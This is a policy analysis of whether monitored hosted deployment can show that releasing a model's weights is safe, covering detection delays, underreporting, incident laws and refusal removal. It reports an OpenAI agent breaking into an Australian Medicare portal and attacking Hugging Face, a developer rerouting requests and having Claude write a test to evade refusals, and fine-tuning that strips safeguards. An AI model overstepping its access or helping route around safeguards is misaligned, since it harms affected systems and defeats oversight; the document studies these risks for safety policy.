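Investigators cited in FOX 13 Seattle's *WA man arrested for assisting in deadly B.C., Canada school shooting* (2026) say that the account's owner began discussing a plan for a mass shooting with someone in Washington State around August 2025, on the chat platform Discord. On 10 February 2026, the owner, who was 18, killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

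OpenAI contacted Canadian police after the attack. It publicly confirmed the June ban on 20 February (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026). O'Leary's letter of 26 February disclosed that the shooter had also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. The FBI arrested the alleged accomplice in October. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

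Details of the chats took longer to emerge. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), published in November, alleges that she used ChatGPT from June 2025 to February 2026, including for help with gun parts. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. Even if the account is accurate, nobody has established that ChatGPT made the attack possible or deadlier. The case illustrates how late such details can emerge, but it is not evidence of uplift towards weapons of mass harm.

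The length of the delay depends on what counts as recognition. OpenAI's system flagged the attacker's first account about eight months before the attack, so by that measure the monitoring worked early. But if OpenAI had counted serious attempts at the end of 2025, it would have left this one out, because its reviewers had not judged it to be serious and could recognize it only after the shooting. Linking the attack to the chatbot was then quick, because the police knew who the attacker was and OpenAI had already banned one of her accounts.

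In other cases, the first public sign of chatbot use came after an attack. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier died as a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT to plan the explosion. After a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, was bombed that May, the FBI reported in less than three weeks that the bomber had used an AI chat program to look up explosives.

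Mother Jones has examined a year of ChatGPT logs from the man charged with the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. By April 2026, Florida had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over advice that the chatbot allegedly gave him, according to The Next Web (2026). The length of the logs does not show how long he planned the attack, because he may also have used the chatbot for other things.

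All of these attackers were dead or in custody soon after the attack, so investigators knew whose devices to search. After a biological attack, investigators may have no suspect, and sometimes no sign that an attack took place.

### Two biological attacks that nobody recognised at first

In September and October 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. They hoped to influence a county election by making voters too ill to vote. The outbreak sickened 751 people, and health officials investigated it at length but did not conclude that it was deliberate. About a year later, in September 1985, Rajneesh publicly accused members of his own commune, and investigators then found a matching strain in its laboratory.

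In the summer of 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo's Kameido district. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials took a sample. The cult had used a strain from an animal vaccine, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The police learned what the cult had done only after its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, nearly two years later. Scientists confirmed the strain from the stored sample between 1999 and 2001.

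These intervals cover only the time to discovery. They exclude the months or years the groups spent preparing, and any time needed to find chatbot logs, since neither group had a chatbot. In both cases the truth came out through events that had little to do with disease surveillance: a split within the commune in one and a different attack in the other. Investigators today have better genetic tools and might have been quicker. But the historical record contains only attacks that somebody eventually understood, so an average delay calculated from it would be too short.

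### The share of attempts that surface in time

Nobody knows the average delay for serious attempts to misuse a model. The eight months assumed here is close to the interval between the ban and the attack at Tumbler Ridge, but one case cannot establish an average, and a biological project might take much longer.

The simplest model is an exponential delay, in which an attempt that has not yet surfaced has the same chance of surfacing every month, however old it is. If the mean delay is L months, the probability that an attempt has surfaced d months after it began is

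1 − exp(−d/L)

With L = 8, of the attempts that someone will eventually recognise, 12% surface within a month, half within five and a half months, and 22% take more than a year.

An attempt that begins in month t of a window lasting T months has T − t months left in which to surface. If use is steady, attempts are equally likely to begin at any point, so the share that surfaces by the end is the average of 1 − exp(−(T − t)/L) over all values of t from 0 to T. Integrating gives

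share surfaced = 1 − (L/T)(1 − exp(−T/L))

The power formula multiplies the average number of attempts by this share and by the sensitivity. The table applies both to the invented service, with 30% sensitivity and a mean delay of eight months.

| Window | Share surfaced by the end | Power if there were no delay | Power with the delay | Zero-event bound after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 5% | 20% | 1% | 290 attempts a month |
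| 3 months | 17% | 59% | 14% | 20 a month |
| 6 months | 30% | 83% | 41% | 5.6 a month |
| 12 months | 48% | 97% | 82% | 1.7 a month |
| 17 months | 59% | 99% | 95% | 1 a month |

The window needed for 95% power grows from ten months to 17, and shorter windows are affected far more. After three months without a recognised attempt, the provider could not rule out 20 attempts a month, and it would learn almost nothing about slow attempts of this kind from a window the length of Mistral's. The 17% also applies to the three months in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues. If their developer relied on incidents for its warning, it would by then have heard about only a sixth of the recognisable attempts begun since the safeguards failed.

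Short windows do badly because time counts twice. A window twice as long contains twice as many attempts, and each has on average twice as long to surface. When T is much smaller than L, the share surfaced is approximately T/(2L), so the expected number of recognised attempts is approximately

attempts per month × sensitivity × T² / (2L)

When this number is small, the power is nearly equal to it and so grows with the square of T. On the invented service, extending the window from one month to two raises the power almost fourfold, from 1.8% to 6.7%. This advantage shrinks as the window approaches the average delay.

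When the window is long, the delay increases the time required by roughly the mean delay. The invented service would need about 14 months for 95% power if the mean delay were four months, 20 months if it were 12 months, and 26 months if it were two years. An error of a few months in L therefore matters less to a provider planning for a year and a half than to one planning for three months.

The exponential model probably overstates how many attempts a short window would reveal, because it assumes some surface almost immediately. If every attempt took exactly eight months to surface, a six-month window would reveal none of them, compared with 30% under the exponential model. The window needed for 95% power would only lengthen from 17 months to 18. Growth in usage also reduces the share of attempts that surface within the window, because more of them begin near its end. If the service grew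 steadily from zero to 10 million users over six months, only 21% of the attempts would surface by the end of that period.

### Corrections from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long had to correct for late reports. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, notice of a diagnosis could take months to reach national health authorities, so the most recent counts were too low and could make the epidemic appear to be slowing. Statisticians used older cases to estimate what share of reports usually arrived within one month, two months and so on, then divided each recent count by the share that should have arrived by that time.

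A provider could do the same for fraud. Suppose past records show that, of the scams it eventually recognises, it finds 40% within a month of their start. If it has found 20 of the scams that began a month ago, it can expect to find about 50 in total.

The method fails for a count of zero, because zero divided by any share is still zero. The provider can instead correct the exposure by weighting each user-month by the probability that an attempt begun in it would have surfaced by now. After six months on the invented service, a user-month from the first day counts for 53%, and one from the last day for almost nothing. This reduces the 60 million user-months to about 17.8 million, and allowing for 30% sensitivity reduces them to 5.3 million. Dividing 3 by 5.3 million gives one attempt per 1.8 million user-months, which is the 5.6 attempts a month in the table.

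Both corrections require the distribution of delays, which a provider cannot safely estimate from its own short record. Anything recognised during a six-month window must have surfaced in under six months, a limit statisticians call right truncation. If the true mean delay were eight months, the attempts recognised within the window would have an average delay of 1.8 months. A provider that took 1.8 months as the true mean would conclude that 72% of recognisable attempts had already surfaced, when the correct figure was 30%.

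Standard methods can adjust for truncation among delays that fit within the window. But a provider with six months of records cannot estimate how many delays are longer than that without assuming a shape for the whole distribution. It needs cases with a longer history, from older models, criminal investigations or other kinds of secret project. Few such cases exist for biological weapons, so publishing the bound for several values of L would be better than choosing one.

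### Waiting after the period of use

A developer could also separate the period of use from the decision. It would count attempts begun in the first T months but wait another W months before publishing the weights, so that even attempts begun on the last day had W months to surface. The extra wait multiplies the share still hidden by exp(−W/L), which gives

share surfaced = 1 − (L/T) × exp(−W/L) × (1 − exp(−T/L))

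For six months of use on the invented service, with the same sensitivity and mean delay, the results are as follows.

| Extra follow-up | Share surfaced | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 41% |
| 3 months | 52% | 61% |
| 6 months | 67% | 70% |
| 12 months | 84% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 83% |

Follow-up cannot raise the power above 83%, because six months of use contain an average of only 1.8 attempts recognisable at 30% sensitivity. A developer that can keep the service running during the wait learns more, because new attempts can also begin and surface. Twelve months of use give 82% power, compared with 70% for six months of use followed by six months of waiting.

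A separate follow-up period makes most sense when a newer model has replaced the old one, because the developer then loses little by holding back the old weights while late cases emerge. A company that publishes a model it first hosted a year earlier, as Musk said xAI would do with Grok 3, has already had much of this follow-up time, even if it didn't use it. Someone has to compare new arrests, court filings and unexplained outbreaks with the accounts that used the old model, since the developer won't otherwise learn of most late cases.

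That comparison requires the old chats. With a mean delay of eight months, 69% of attempts take more than 90 days to surface. A provider that deletes chats after 90 days will by then have lost the ones in which those attempts began. Keeping everyone's chats for a year and a half would solve this, but it would considerably reduce the privacy of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The provider could keep only the chats of flagged accounts, but it would have no record of the attempts its classifiers missed, which are the ones most likely to surface late.

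## Incidents that are known but not reported

Underreporting means that the developer or another party knows of an incident but does not tell the public or the people deciding on publication. The invented service reaches 95% power in 17 months only if those people know about every attempt the provider has recognised. Staff at the company may know about all of these attempts, but a regulator, customer or journalist knows only what the company or someone else has passed on. Better classifiers would not reduce underreporting, because someone already knows about the incident.

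### How much an outsider learns from silence

If the developer reports each recognised attempt independently with the same probability, the average number of attempts an outsider hears about is the average number the developer recognises multiplied by that probability. The outsider needs an average of three reported attempts for 95% power, so if the probability is one half, the developer must recognise an average of six. At 30% sensitivity, that requires an average of 20 attempts that have had time to surface. With one attempt a month and a mean delay of eight months, this takes about 28 months.

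The table shows what an outsider can infer when different shares of known incidents are reported. The last row uses a share typical of drug side-effect reporting.

| Recognised attempts reported | Window for 95% power | Power of a 12-month window | Zero-event bound after 12 silent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | 82% | 1.7 attempts a month |
| 50% | 28 months | 58% | 3.5 a month |
| 10% | 9 years | 16% | 17 a month |
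| 6% | 14.5 years | 10% | 29 a month |

If neither the developer nor an outsider learns of an attempt for a year, the outsider should therefore change their estimate of the attempt rate less than the developer does. Suppose both initially consider one attempt a month and one every two months equally likely. After 12 months, the developer should assign a 30% probability to the higher rate. An outsider who expects half of recognised attempts to become public should assign it 39%.

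Assuming that each attempt is reported independently overstates the outsider's power, because a company usually decides by policy what to disclose. If there is a 50% chance that it reports every attempt and a 50% chance that it reports none, the average reporting rate is still one half, but the outsider's power cannot exceed 50%, however long the observation window lasts.

A developer can remove most of this disadvantage by stating how many attempts it recognised, even if the number is zero. An outsider who believes the statement and knows what the developer counted as an attempt then has the same evidence as the developer. If the developer says nothing, the outsider can't tell whether it recognised any attempts.

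### The weapons questions to ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). The newspaper's sources included researchers who study biological weapons and current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI said that most of the questions concerned poisons (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

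Nobody has established what these people intended. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that users asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and that people familiar with the exchanges said it was unclear whether the users were really trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots. One ChatGPT user who asked about a poison also said something about killing their parents. This could have been a threat or a tasteless test, and the police could have investigated which it was in ways that a reviewer with only a chat log cannot.

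OpenAI told the Journal that it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible real-world dangers. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. This answer is reasonable if its investigators looked into the users and found no credible danger. Outsiders cannot judge whether the answer is reasonable without knowing how many of the users the company investigated, and how thoroughly.

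The reports are also not enough to estimate a base rate. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* refers to the whole period since then. If "hundreds" meant 300 people and ChatGPT had 700 million users throughout, the rate would be one person per 7 million user-months over three months, or one per 28 million over a year. Both figures are close to the invented service's one attempt per 10 million, but they count dangerous requests, and perhaps few or none of those were serious attempts.

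According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, and the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. The public learned of the banned users only in July 2026, through a newspaper with inside sources. If OpenAI had been considering publishing the weights at the start of 2026, its staff would have had hundreds of cases to assess that the public had not seen.

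### When OpenAI tells the police

In 2025, OpenAI referred an account to police only if it posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account did not meet this threshold. OpenAI told Canadian ministers in a February 2026 letter that it had made the threshold "more flexible" several months earlier, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

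OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible" alongside the more flexible criteria. It adds that most enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user.

Requiring imminent danger before reporting a user makes sense for a threatened shooting, where the police may have only hours to act, but it works poorly for a biological project. Someone who has spent two months on a pathogen and needs another year is making a serious attempt that poses no imminent danger. A company could apply its threshold correctly and never report that person.

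The number of referrals used to be small. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) dates that report to 2 May. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to review about ten cases and settle the criteria for referral. The investigators wanted to notify the police far more often, but the legal team argued for users' privacy. The company has pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

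One disputed case concerned a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT role-playing an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. Most people who alarm a reviewer will never attack anyone, whether or not the police visit them, so the lack of known violence doesn't show that the decision was right.

OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which relays a company post. At that pace the yearly total would be about 800, or 27 to 53 times the earlier figure. As with the jump in Anthropic's bans, changes in enforcement and in the number of users could explain much of this rise. OpenAI gave no breakdown by type of case, so the total may include no cases involving a biological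 weapon. It has promised to publish its first report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027.

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. He suggests that AI companies file suspicious activity reports with federal investigators, as banks do, according to SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026). US banks generally have 30 days to file after detecting a suspicious transaction, and they don't have to establish that anyone committed a crime. If AI companies had a similar duty, people outside the company would learn of serious attempts much more often. But banks file over four million reports a year, and if AI companies reported chats on a similar scale, police would face large numbers of false alarms, as providers' own reviewers do.

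Child protection reports show that AI companies can report at that scale. US law requires online services to report apparent sexual exploitation of children to a national clearinghouse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. Much of the gap between this number and the police referrals must reflect a difference in how common the two kinds of case are. But the law also defines fairly clearly what companies must report, and no comparable definition exists for a suspected weapons project.

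Like developers, some outside experts keep what they know about incidents confidential. In Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), specialists who assess threats of violence for schools, employers and the police described a rise in high-risk cases involving chatbots. Their evidence came from confidential investigations, and they declined to name the models other than ChatGPT. A developer waiting for outside confirmation might never hear of such a case, even if its own model was involved.

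### The Medicare portal, from breach to disclosure

An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending, and no human was misusing it. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

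The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, eastern Australian time, but most accounts date it to 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
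|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a public inbox they check once a day | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | 89 |
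| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The breach went unnoticed in OpenAI's records for up to 55 days, which count toward the surfacing delay. The company then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. OpenAI later explained that it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The remaining 13 days passed inside the Australian government. For the invented service, a month between recognition and reporting would lengthen an outsider's window from 28 months to 29.

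The first 55 days could easily have been much longer. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It began that review because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it might not have done so otherwise.

In another case, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it until Reuters reported the story, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Omitting repeats of known behaviour would be harmless in a list of problems, but it would make a count of incidents too low to estimate their rate.

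On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing unintended behaviour by models and published six reports, the earliest about an event in October 2025. An incident can qualify even if it harmed no one, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework does not cover a person using a model to plan an attack. OpenAI warned that the six reports do not show how often unintended behaviour occurs.

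### What the law requires

No US federal rule requires an AI company to report users who ask about biological weapons or poisons, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* notes. California, New York and the European Union have laws on incidents involving the most capable models.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
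| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

A blocked attempt does not normally count under any of them. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". For human misuse of a hosted model, this means actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and the law limits "catastrophic" to risks on the scale of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage. A developer that stopped someone halfway through a weapons project would not have to report it. If a model deceives its developer in a way that materially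 increases catastrophic risk, however, the developer must report it even if nobody has been harmed.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have gone further by requiring reports of unauthorised use of a model when the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Some serious attempts at misuse might have met that test. Later amendments brought the act largely into line with California's definitions.

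In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, a provider should report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model contributed to the harm. The harm must already have happened, so a suspected attempt does not trigger a report.

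A provider could therefore recognise a dozen serious attempts during a closed deployment window, stop them all, and comply with all three laws without reporting any. The absence of reports under these laws is evidence about completed harm, which even a bad model would rarely cause in so short a time.

The public learns less than the regulator, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from their models, so a developer that falsely announces it recognised no serious attempts takes on some legal risk. That risk makes such an announcement better evidence than silence.

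### Why incident databases cannot supply a rate

Several organisations collect AI incidents from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one such monitor, which uses AI to summarise and classify incidents. Its entry on the ChatGPT questions, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, treats the conduct of hundreds of users as one incident. Another entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), covers tests by security experts hired by AI companies. Adding up the entries would therefore give hundreds of real users the same weight as an exercise that involved no members of the public.

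Even if these entries were split correctly, the number of stories could rise without any rise in incidents. Journalists cover what their sources tell them and what interests readers, so coverage can increase because a lawsuit has opened a company's files or because a new model has made the subject fashionable. A database built from those stories also cannot give a rate of incidents, because it does not record how many people used each model without incident. The monitor is useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of harm occur, but a category with no entries may still include incidents that nobody reported to a journalist.

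### The comparison with drugs and vaccines

Drug regulators have relied on incomplete reports for decades. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects doctors reported with the number that occurred. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

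If developers reported serious attempts at the rate implied by the 94% figure, an outsider watching the hypothetical service would need 14.5 years. Nobody has measured the share of AI misuse that developers report, and it may be quite different. Doctors fail to report mostly because they are busy or unsure of the cause, while a developer has to consider lawyers, customers and a planned release.

Vaccine safety is the best evidence against this pessimism, because regulators have twice acted on a handful of reports. RotaShield, a vaccine against a common cause of severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that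 October. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

In April 2021, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of blood clots among more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women under 50 with clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low platelet count. This combination was so unusual that six cases were enough to prompt the recommendation. The pause lasted ten days, during which the number of known cases of the syndrome rose to 15.

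RotaShield was a harder case, because some infants suffer intussusception without any vaccine. With about 1.5 million doses given, the CDC expected 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination by chance alone, more than the reporting system had received. The timing made the reports suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after their first dose. The CDC also knew that doctors underreport, and early results from studies of medical records suggested that the vaccine raised the risk.

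Officials could make both decisions because the harm had distinctive symptoms or timing and because they knew roughly how many doses people had received. Serious attempts to misuse a model are not distinctive in this way. The five biology projects Anthropic described still looked much like ordinary research after long investigations, and an attack planned with a chatbot may leave the same evidence as one planned from books. The developer can count its users, as officials could count doses, but an outsider often has only a company-wide total that covers several models.

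In these cases, a few reports were enough to reveal a danger. Establishing safety from an absence of reports is harder, but vaccine regulators can sometimes do it because the harms they look for are relatively common. If 6.8 million doses had produced no reports, and doctors reported only 6% of cases, the zero-event bound would be about one case per 136,000 doses, well below RotaShield's risk. For the invented service, a year with no reports and the same reporting share would leave a bound 29 times higher than the assumed rate of attempts.

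Vaccine reports also come from people with no stake in the product, such as parents, nurses and doctors. US rules require manufacturers to report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, even if the cause is unproven. A person misusing a chatbot won't report the attempt, and there is no victim to report it until an attack succeeds. Usually only the provider can see the misuse, and the provider may also be the company waiting to publish the weights.

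## Why use before weight release differs from use after it

Suppose a provider would recognise and promptly report every serious attempt at misuse, and has seen none. If it publishes the weights on that basis, it assumes that people will misuse the downloaded weights about as often as they misused the monitored service. That assumption holds only if the downloaded model and the monitored service are alike in who uses them, which safeguards protect them, how people have modified them and how long they are used.

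### People who stay away from a monitored service

Monitoring a hosted model will deter some people planning mass harm, who give up because they expect the provider to notice them. It may displace others, who move to another model or wait for the weights to be released. The provider's records look the same in all these cases, but the risk after release differs. Someone who has given up for good adds nothing to that risk, while someone who waited begins on release day. Release also ends the monitoring that deterred people, so some who gave up may try again.

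An announced release date makes it easy to wait for the weights. Mistral said at the start that its preview would last about three weeks. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) presented a model available only through Tinker, the company's hosted fine-tuning service, and said the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Someone with a year-long project loses almost nothing by waiting a week. On the invented service, with 30% sensitivity and a mean delay of eight months, one week of hosted use would give a power of about 0.1%. Thinking Machines tied the wait to the safety tests and did not present it as a way to count misuse.

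People who wait for the weights also shift misuse attempts from before the release to after it. Suppose the people who would misuse a model would together make an average of one attempt a month, and half of them wait out a six-month API-only period. The API then receives an average of three attempts instead of six, and the other three begin as soon as the weights are released. Nobody knows how common this is, because the provider's logs don't record people who wait.

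Users who don't know that a model's weights will be released have no reason to wait for them. Before launching Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines tested early versions on the coding tool OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha to see how well they did on real programming tasks. A developer could use the same approach to study misuse without announcing a release date.

The two groups of users differ for other reasons too. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and most of the researchers in its biology cases got around that restriction, which they would not need to do with downloaded weights. Running a large model takes equipment, though. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company's first Inkling model needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, even in a compressed format. A novice who might misuse a free chatbot may not manage that,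 so misuse seen on a hosted service could overstate how much novices would misuse the released weights. But other companies also host Inkling, and a novice could use a host that monitors less closely than the developer would.

If only half of would-be misusers use the hosted service, the hypothetical service receives one attempt every two months instead of one a month. The developer then needs 28 months to reach 95% power instead of 17. An outsider who hears about half of the recognised attempts needs 48 months instead of 28. The table gives the figures for smaller shares.

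| Would-be misusers on the service | Developer's window | Outsider's window | Developer's zero-event bound after 12 silent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | 28 months | 1.7 attempts a month |
| 50% | 28 months | 4 years | 3.5 a month |
| 25% | 4 years | about 7 years | 7 a month |
| 10% | 9 years | about 17 years | 17 a month |

The bound in the last column covers everyone who would misuse the model, including people who avoid the service. A developer can't estimate the share who avoid it from its own records. If misusers made one attempt a month in total but half of them avoided the service, the logs would look the same as if they made one every two months and all used it. Those who stay away are probably more careful, so they may be more dangerous than those the developer can observe.

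### Where Anthropic's misusers went

The best evidence of displacement comes from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers was already sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the developer changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. The developer also added an automatic test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code. Anthropic says the developer had presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

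Once such a change takes effect, Anthropic's classifiers have less to block, so a count of blocked requests falls even though the research continues.

The bird-flu researcher kept using Claude but worked with two of Anthropic's weakest models, switching to the second when the company retired the first. Anthropic concludes that the safeguards on its stronger models forced the researcher to use weaker ones, which substantially limited how much Claude could help. Publishing the weights of a stronger model would have removed that limit.

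Some misusers already combine hosted models with models they control. In one conventional weapons case in Anthropic's report, someone in China used Claude to build military targeting software and connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. The report also describes a group in Russia that was designing attack drones with a small language model on board. A remote service that logs every exchange would be of little use for running a drone's onboard model, so a closed deployment could not show how often people would try to build such drones.

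The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. That case was illicit distillation, in which someone covertly collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Anthropic has seen no such attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so the case presumably involved a Fable model.

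A record of little observed misuse may mean that the safeguards work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology, and in the chikungunya and bird-flu cases, people who met restrictions turned to other models. A guarded model's record may also be weak evidence of what people would do with an unguarded one. Both can be true, and neither supports publishing the weights. If the classifiers kept misusers away, a developer cannot cite the lack of observed misuse as a reason to release the model without them.

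Limited access may also explain why the report has no cases involving Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The general public can't use either model, so few people had the chance to misuse them. The report also covers only notable cases, so people could have misused a model without it appearing there.

A provider could learn more by comparing attempts per user-month on two equally capable models with different safeguards. Anthropic's cases don't allow this comparison, because its lightly guarded models are also less capable. Someone who wants expert help with biology has little reason to use Haiku 4.5 unless the better models refuse, so the number of such people on Haiku is probably lower than the number who would use a strong model that didn't refuse.

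### Why refusals do not last

When a provider publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the provider's classifiers or account bans. The model keeps its tendency to refuse, because refusal training changes the weights. But this training mostly teaches the model when to withhold an answer and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so further training can reverse it. Thinking Machines cites research suggesting that the tendency to refuse is shallow, depending largely on one identifiable pattern in the model's internal activity and on the first few words of each answer.

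In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b additional reinforcement learning before its release, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Few people could repeat this work, but once one person has published a modified version, anyone can download it. Casper and colleagues report that someone has deliberately disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models. They add that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can only make removing them harder. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals.

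Refusal scores for the original model are therefore a poor guide to what people can do with the weights. On FORTRESS, a safety test that includes adversarial prompts, Thinking Machines reports 78% for Inkling, 36% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for the hosted Claude Fable 5. These differences matter to a business that runs the model as supplied. The model card also recommends adding separate filters, which is sensible for that business, but a misuser would leave them out.

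Modified models can also become the main tools for a harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Monitoring use of the original generators on a hosted service would not have shown how people would use versions that did not exist yet.

Removing dangerous material from the training data could be more durable, because users can't unlock knowledge a model never learned. The evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and used about half as much of several other biology datasets. To test the effect of this reduction, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved the data. After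 they removed both models' refusals, the two performed similarly on biology. If filtering did work, the model would change less after release, so a closed deployment without observed catastrophic misuse would be better evidence about use after release.

### Testing the modified model before release

A provider that offers hosted fine-tuning can see what kinds of data customers train on, how much the training weakens the model's refusals, and whether some customers then use the resulting model to cause harm. Hosted fine-tuning is closer to open-weight use than ordinary chat is, but the provider still keeps logs. If it finds no misuse, that could mean either that misuse is rare or that logging deterred people who would have misused open weights.

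In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer acts as the attacker and trains a version of its own model to be as harmful as possible. This doesn't require real misusers or months of waiting. Thinking Machines and OpenAI have both done it before publishing weights, with different degrees of effort.

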